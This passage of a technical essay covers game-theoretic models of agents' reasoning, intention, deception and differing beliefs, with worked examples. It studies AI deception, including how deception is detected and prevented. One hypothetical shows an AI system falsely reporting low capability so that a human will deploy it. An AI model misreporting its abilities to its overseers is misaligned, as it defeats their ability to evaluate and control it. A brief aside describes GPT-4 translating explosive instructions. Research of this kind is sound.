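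Even if access to the program did help, the reasoning patterns may not have been the cause. To control for the effects of the window itself and of extra thinking time, Antos and Pfeffer kept the window plain and gave everyone the same two minutes. But no group received a different kind of advice. A principal might have done as well if told only the probability that the agent was a goal-lover. That probability saves him a difficult calculation whether or not anyone explains the patterns.

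### Later work on advice and explanations

No one seems to have replicated the experiment. Antos (2011), summarizing his thesis in *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, describes the scores as a "heuristic quantification" of each pattern's effects and cites the same experiment.

The closest later work, *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024), explains decisions by simulating the next turn of a game many times to estimate what an action would be worth to every player, how the others would probably act, and whose interests coincide. These explanations do not separate a change in another player's payoffs from a change in that player's beliefs, so they give less information than the four patterns about why the player would respond.

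Orner and colleagues tested the explanations on 23 people who knew Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances and war. Each person rated a better and a worse strategy before and after seeing an explanation. With all the kinds of explanation combined, people became more willing to choose the better strategy in 65% of cases and less willing in none. In a second study, 33 students chose a message to send in a three-player game about avoiding punishment for a robbery, and in 73% of cases the explanation moved them towards the better message. But "better" meant a higher expected payoff, which was one of the things the explanations displayed. The studies show that the explanations persuaded people but don't establish that seeing them helped anyone win more.

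In other experiments, people get advice while they play. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), 41 people played twelve games of Diplomacy while a program suggested moves and messages. Novices accepted its advice more often than veterans did, and both groups accepted more of the moves than of the messages.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divide a pension among investments, see an AI system's recommendation and can then revise their choice. Some see only the recommended numbers, while others also get a verbal rationale. Antos and Pfeffer left open whether the reasons helped the players in the game on the coloured board or whether the numbers were enough. Making the same comparison in that game could settle the question.

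## Intended effects, deception and differing beliefs

Someone who knows all of an agent's reasons for an action may not know which of them the agent acts on. An agent's action can affect another agent even if the first agent has no incentive to produce that effect. An agent can also have an incentive to produce an effect but act for some other reason.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys a neighbour's car, as he knew it would, but that wasn't why he started it.

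By their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for it, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the insurance pays 10, the garage is worth 4 to the man, and he doesn't care about the car. He gains 6 by starting the fire and nothing by leaving the garage alone. If the insurer were going to pay either way, he would gain 10 by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed either way, he would still gain 6 by starting the fire and nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

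### Incentive without intention

Now suppose the man bears his neighbour a grudge, and the loss of the car is worth 1 to him. The fire is then worth 7 to him, partly because it destroys the car, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the car. But if the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would still leave the garage alone, because that would be worth 10 to him, so he burns it for the money even though he is glad to see the car destroyed.

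If the grudge is worth 5, the fire is worth 11 to him. Without a fire, he would get only 10 if the money were guaranteed and only 5 if the loss of the car were guaranteed. He would get 15 if both were guaranteed, which is more than the fire is worth, so he intends both. The threshold is a grudge worth 4, the value of the garage. Above that, he would burn the garage even if he already had the money.

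The formal definition covers such combined reasons. Write π for the strategy the agent follows, π̂ for an alternative it could have followed, and U for its total utility. Let Y be a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and let Yπ be the values these variables take under π. The agent intends the outcome if, for some Y and π̂,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U(Yπ) under π̂],

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. The second condition excludes the car when the grudge is weak, since the money is enough on its own.

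The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that outcome, because it would have happened whatever he did.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. The graph therefore cannot show whether an effect is intended or merely matters to the agent. The employer who buys the tool intends the worker's effort, because she would have preferred to get it without paying for the tool. She also foresees that his payoff will be 2 higher, but she cannot intend this, because no path leads from his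 payoff to hers. For the same reason, she would not intend his loss if she used the fine.

That would not excuse the fine. Ward and colleagues capture only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when somebody bombs a plane for the insurance money. Hammond and colleagues adapt to games an older measure of blame that does not require intention. It starts with how much more likely the action made the harm, then reduces this if the person would have lost something by acting differently. The fire raises the probability of losing the car from 0 to 1, and in the version without a grudge, the man would have lost 6 by leaving the garage alone. If the constant that sets how much such a loss counts as an excuse is 60, his blame is 1 × (60 − 6)/60 = 0.9.

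### Inferring intention from behaviour

An observer may not know what an agent believes or values, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when somebody guarantees that outcome. The two definitions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and switches strategy only when it strictly gains.

They apply this test to an AI agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When earlier researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it had collected the coin in training. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

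The test is harder to apply to a language model, because words that guarantee an outcome may also affect the model's response in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that, by naming the subject, the added sentence may also have helped GPT-4 recognise it or changed how much weight GPT-4 gave to avoiding harm.

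### Honest signals and deceptive ones

To define deception, one needs the agents' beliefs as well as their intentions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a procedure for checking whether one agent, the sender, deceives another, the target, about some proposition. The answer is yes if, in at least one possible circumstance, four things are true together:

- the sender intends to cause the target's decision;
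- the target believes the proposition;
- the sender does not believe it;
- the proposition is false.

Suppose Greta is selling a boat and knows whether the hull is sound. A guarantee would cost her nothing if the hull is sound and more than the sale is worth if it is rotten. If the hull is sound, she offers the guarantee, and the buyer infers that the hull is sound and buys the boat. Greta is signalling to influence his decision, but he ends up believing something true.

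Now suppose nobody offers guarantees, and Greta doesn't show the buyer a survey that found rot. The buyer knows that half of all such boats are rotten, that half of sellers have a survey, whatever the state of the hull, and that any seller with a good survey would show it. He therefore puts the probability of a sound hull at 0.25/0.75, or one in three, and offers a low price. Greta has withheld information to influence him, but he doesn't believe that the hull is sound. If he naively assumed that a boat shown without a survey must be sound, all four conditions would hold and her silence would deceive him.

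Deception is therefore not a fifth reasoning pattern. If Greta painted over the rot, she would change what the buyer could learn by looking, which is revealing-denying. She would use the same paths in the diagram if she scraped off old paint to show him sound wood.

When the target is unsure, it is less clear whether deception has occurred. In the partly separating equilibrium with certificates, an employer hires some certificate holders although she puts their probability of talent at only 0.6. An untalented holder whom she hires has deceived her if believing something means acting as though it were true, but not if it means being nearly certain. Her estimate of the odds was correct under either definition.

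Other definitions leave out the sender's intentions and beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title takes its formal definition from signalling theory in animal studies, and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure a benefit. Such definitions are easier to apply to an AI system because nobody has to establish what it believes. But they could also cover a salesman who earns commissions by making false claims that he sincerely believes.

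Preventing deception is also different from preventing influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compares two methods. Shielding uses the check to block deceptive strategies, while the other method changes the training objective so that the sender gains nothing by influencing the target. In one example, both methods found the best honest strategy. In a second, where the sender could gain only by influencing the target, shielding again found it, but an agent trained by the other method could not learn anything useful.

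### Changes that other agents know about

An action's effect on other people also depends on whether they know about it when they choose their strategies. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the agents learn of it before choosing their strategies and can adapt, and post-policy if they have already chosen. One finds the effect of a pre-policy intervention by changing the game and then solving it, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then making the change. The distinction depends on what the agents know, not on the order in which they move.

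The same intervention can have opposite effects in the two cases. In the separating equilibrium with certificates, talented workers take the course and the employer hires only them. Suppose the college then gives every worker a free certificate without requiring the course.

| | Workers hired | Talented worker's payoff | Other worker's payoff | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No free certificates** | half | 2 | 0 | 1 |
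| **Free certificates, employer unaware** | all | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| **Free certificates, employer aware** | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An employer who doesn't know about the free certificates keeps her old rule and hires everybody. An employer who knows about them learns nothing from them, so she puts each applicant's probability of talent at 0.5 and hires nobody. The free certificates therefore help talented workers in the first case, but those workers lose their jobs in the second. The first calculation might be right if the college surprised employers once, but a college that did this every year could hardly hide it from them.

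Hammond and colleagues analyse both kinds of intervention in their version of the job market, where workers are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. If somebody forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it, the expected payoff is 4.25. The firm's knowledge does not explain the whole difference, because the interventions also differ. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, suppose the firm knows that every worker was forced to go. It then gains an average of 0.5 by hiring and loses an average of 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires everybody, and a worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

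The same question arises in supply chains, where the effect of a disruption at one firm depends on how the other firms adapt and whether they know about it (Fox, 2024, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*).

### Steering a group through one agent

If agents adapt to one another, changing one of them may be enough to steer the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues test this on AI agents that learn to cooperate in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such a group may have several equilibria equally good for the shared task, although its designers prefer one. Guiding every agent at once can be impractical, for example when the agents are all the cars at a busy junction.

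Liu and colleagues add a node to the diagram with an arrow into one chosen agent's decision. They implement the node as a small neural network that receives the agent's observations and a measure of an extra goal, and passes guidance to the part of the agent that evaluates its actions. All the agents earn reward for the shared task, but only the chosen agent also earns it for the extra goal. The others keep learning, so they can adapt to the chosen agent's new behaviour.

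The method is meant to make the desired total reward more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, some intervention of this kind does not make that reward less likely, and that a best intervention exists. The guarantee is weak, because even the best intervention might achieve very little.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In Hanabi, the extra goal was to follow a convention that human players use. When one agent was guided, groups whose members learned independently did about as well at the shared task as groups trained centrally. When every agent was guided, groups did similarly well at the shared task but often failed to achieve the extra goal. When Liu and colleagues rewarded one agent for the extra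 goal without the added network, the group achieved that goal but did worse at the shared task.

Liu and colleagues take high scores for following the convention as strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium. The scores show that the agents followed the convention, but an equilibrium also requires that no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. The researchers acknowledge that designers must already know the diagram's structure, and that the analysis mainly concerns a single target. Because they chose the target in advance, the experiments don't show how to pick the right agent.

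In a coordination game, the chosen agent can influence the others the way Petra influenced Oscar. Once she goes to the restaurant that matches the hat, he has a reason to go there too. This is manipulation in the technical sense, even though everybody benefits.

### Agents who believe they are in different games

The calculations so far mostly assume that all agents know which game they are playing. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example to show why an agent's own view of the situation matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else. Finding an agent's reasons therefore requires a diagram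 of the situation as the agent believes it to be.

In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2008) connect several multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in a network. Each node is a MAID that represents one way an agent might think about the game, and it can refer to other nodes to represent what that agent thinks about the other agents. These references can form a loop, as when two agents reason about each other's reasoning. The network also represents an agent's best strategy separately from what the agent will actually do.

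Their example comes from baseball. The manager of the hitting team can tell a runner to try to steal a base, and the manager of the pitching team can call a pitch-out, which makes a stealing runner easier to catch. The expected payoffs below are the hitting manager's, calculated from Gal and Pfeffer's probabilities and payoffs for when the hitting team is ahead. The pitching manager gets the same amounts with the signs reversed.

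| | Pitch-out | Ordinary pitch |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner steals** | −26 | −4 |
| **Runner stays** | 10 | 0 |

The runner should stay whatever the pitching manager does, so the best reply is an ordinary pitch. (Gal and Pfeffer report an equilibrium in which both managers randomise, but their printed numbers don't support it.) Now suppose experts have publicly recommended stealing, and the hitting manager could blame them if it went wrong. The pitching manager thinks she will follow their advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise make her best choice. He then expects

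0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2

from a pitch-out and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from an ordinary pitch, so he calls the pitch-out. Her best strategy is the same as before, but he is responding to what he expects her to do.

Networks of influence diagrams can represent the same situations as Bayesian games, the standard model in economics for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, but a Bayesian game may be exponentially larger than the equivalent network. Gal and Pfeffer report that a program based on such a network beat the top entries from a rock-paper-scissors competition without knowing its opponents' strategies in advance.

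Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop the common prior, an assumption they attribute to these networks. Under a common prior, all agents' beliefs come from the same initial probabilities and differ only because the agents have different private information. In their model, each possible game specifies what every agent in it believes about which game is the real one. Since those games include beliefs too, the model can represent what one agent thinks another thinks, to any depth.

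In one example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system after it reports whether its capability is low or high. The capability is high with probability 0.1. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human can see the real capability and wants to test the system's honesty, so she gets 1 if she deploys an honest system, −5 if she deploys a dishonest one and 0 if she doesn't deploy it. The system wrongly believes that she cannot see its capability, and that she gets 1 for deploying it if its capability is low and −5 if its capability is high.

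The game the system believes it is playing has an equilibrium in which it always reports low capability and the human deploys it only after that report. She would then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying it. In the real game, a highly capable system that follows this strategy gives a false report, and the human rejects it. The outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. The system tries to deceive her but fails because she doesn't believe the report.

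The two games also differ in which of the four patterns are present. In the real game, the system's report changes what the human would gain by deploying it, so the system's reason to be honest is manipulation in the technical sense. In the game the system believes it is playing, none of the patterns is present. The report doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs, and it isn't signalling because the system's capability doesn't affect the system's own payoff. The report could matter in that game only if the human responded to it in a way that well-distinguishing strategies rule out.

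Foxabbott and colleagues show that their model has Nash equilibria, but argue that agents who follow them can behave strangely when their beliefs conflict. They propose limiting how many levels of belief each agent considers, then finding the best responses at the deepest level and working back up to the real game.

Antos and Pfeffer had already extended the four reasoning patterns to Bayesian games, with or without a common prior. They represent a game as a set of blocks, each containing a model of the world and a set of beliefs, with arrows showing how the blocks depend on one another. In their example, an intelligence agency contains either no traitors or exactly two, whom they call confederates. The patterns let a loyal member decide whom to suspect without the usual method of computing every equilibrium and comparing each with what the members have done.

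Because the number of confederates is fixed, evidence about one person is relevant to everybody else. Suppose the loyal member has five colleagues, the probability that there are two confederates is 0.2, and all ten pairs are equally likely. Each colleague belongs to four of the pairs, so the probability that he is a confederate is 0.2 × 4/10 = 0.08. If she discovers that somebody deliberately falsified an item and only one colleague could have done it, he must be a confederate. Exactly one of the other four must be his partner, so the probability for each of them rises from 0.08 to 0.25, even if none of them handled the item.
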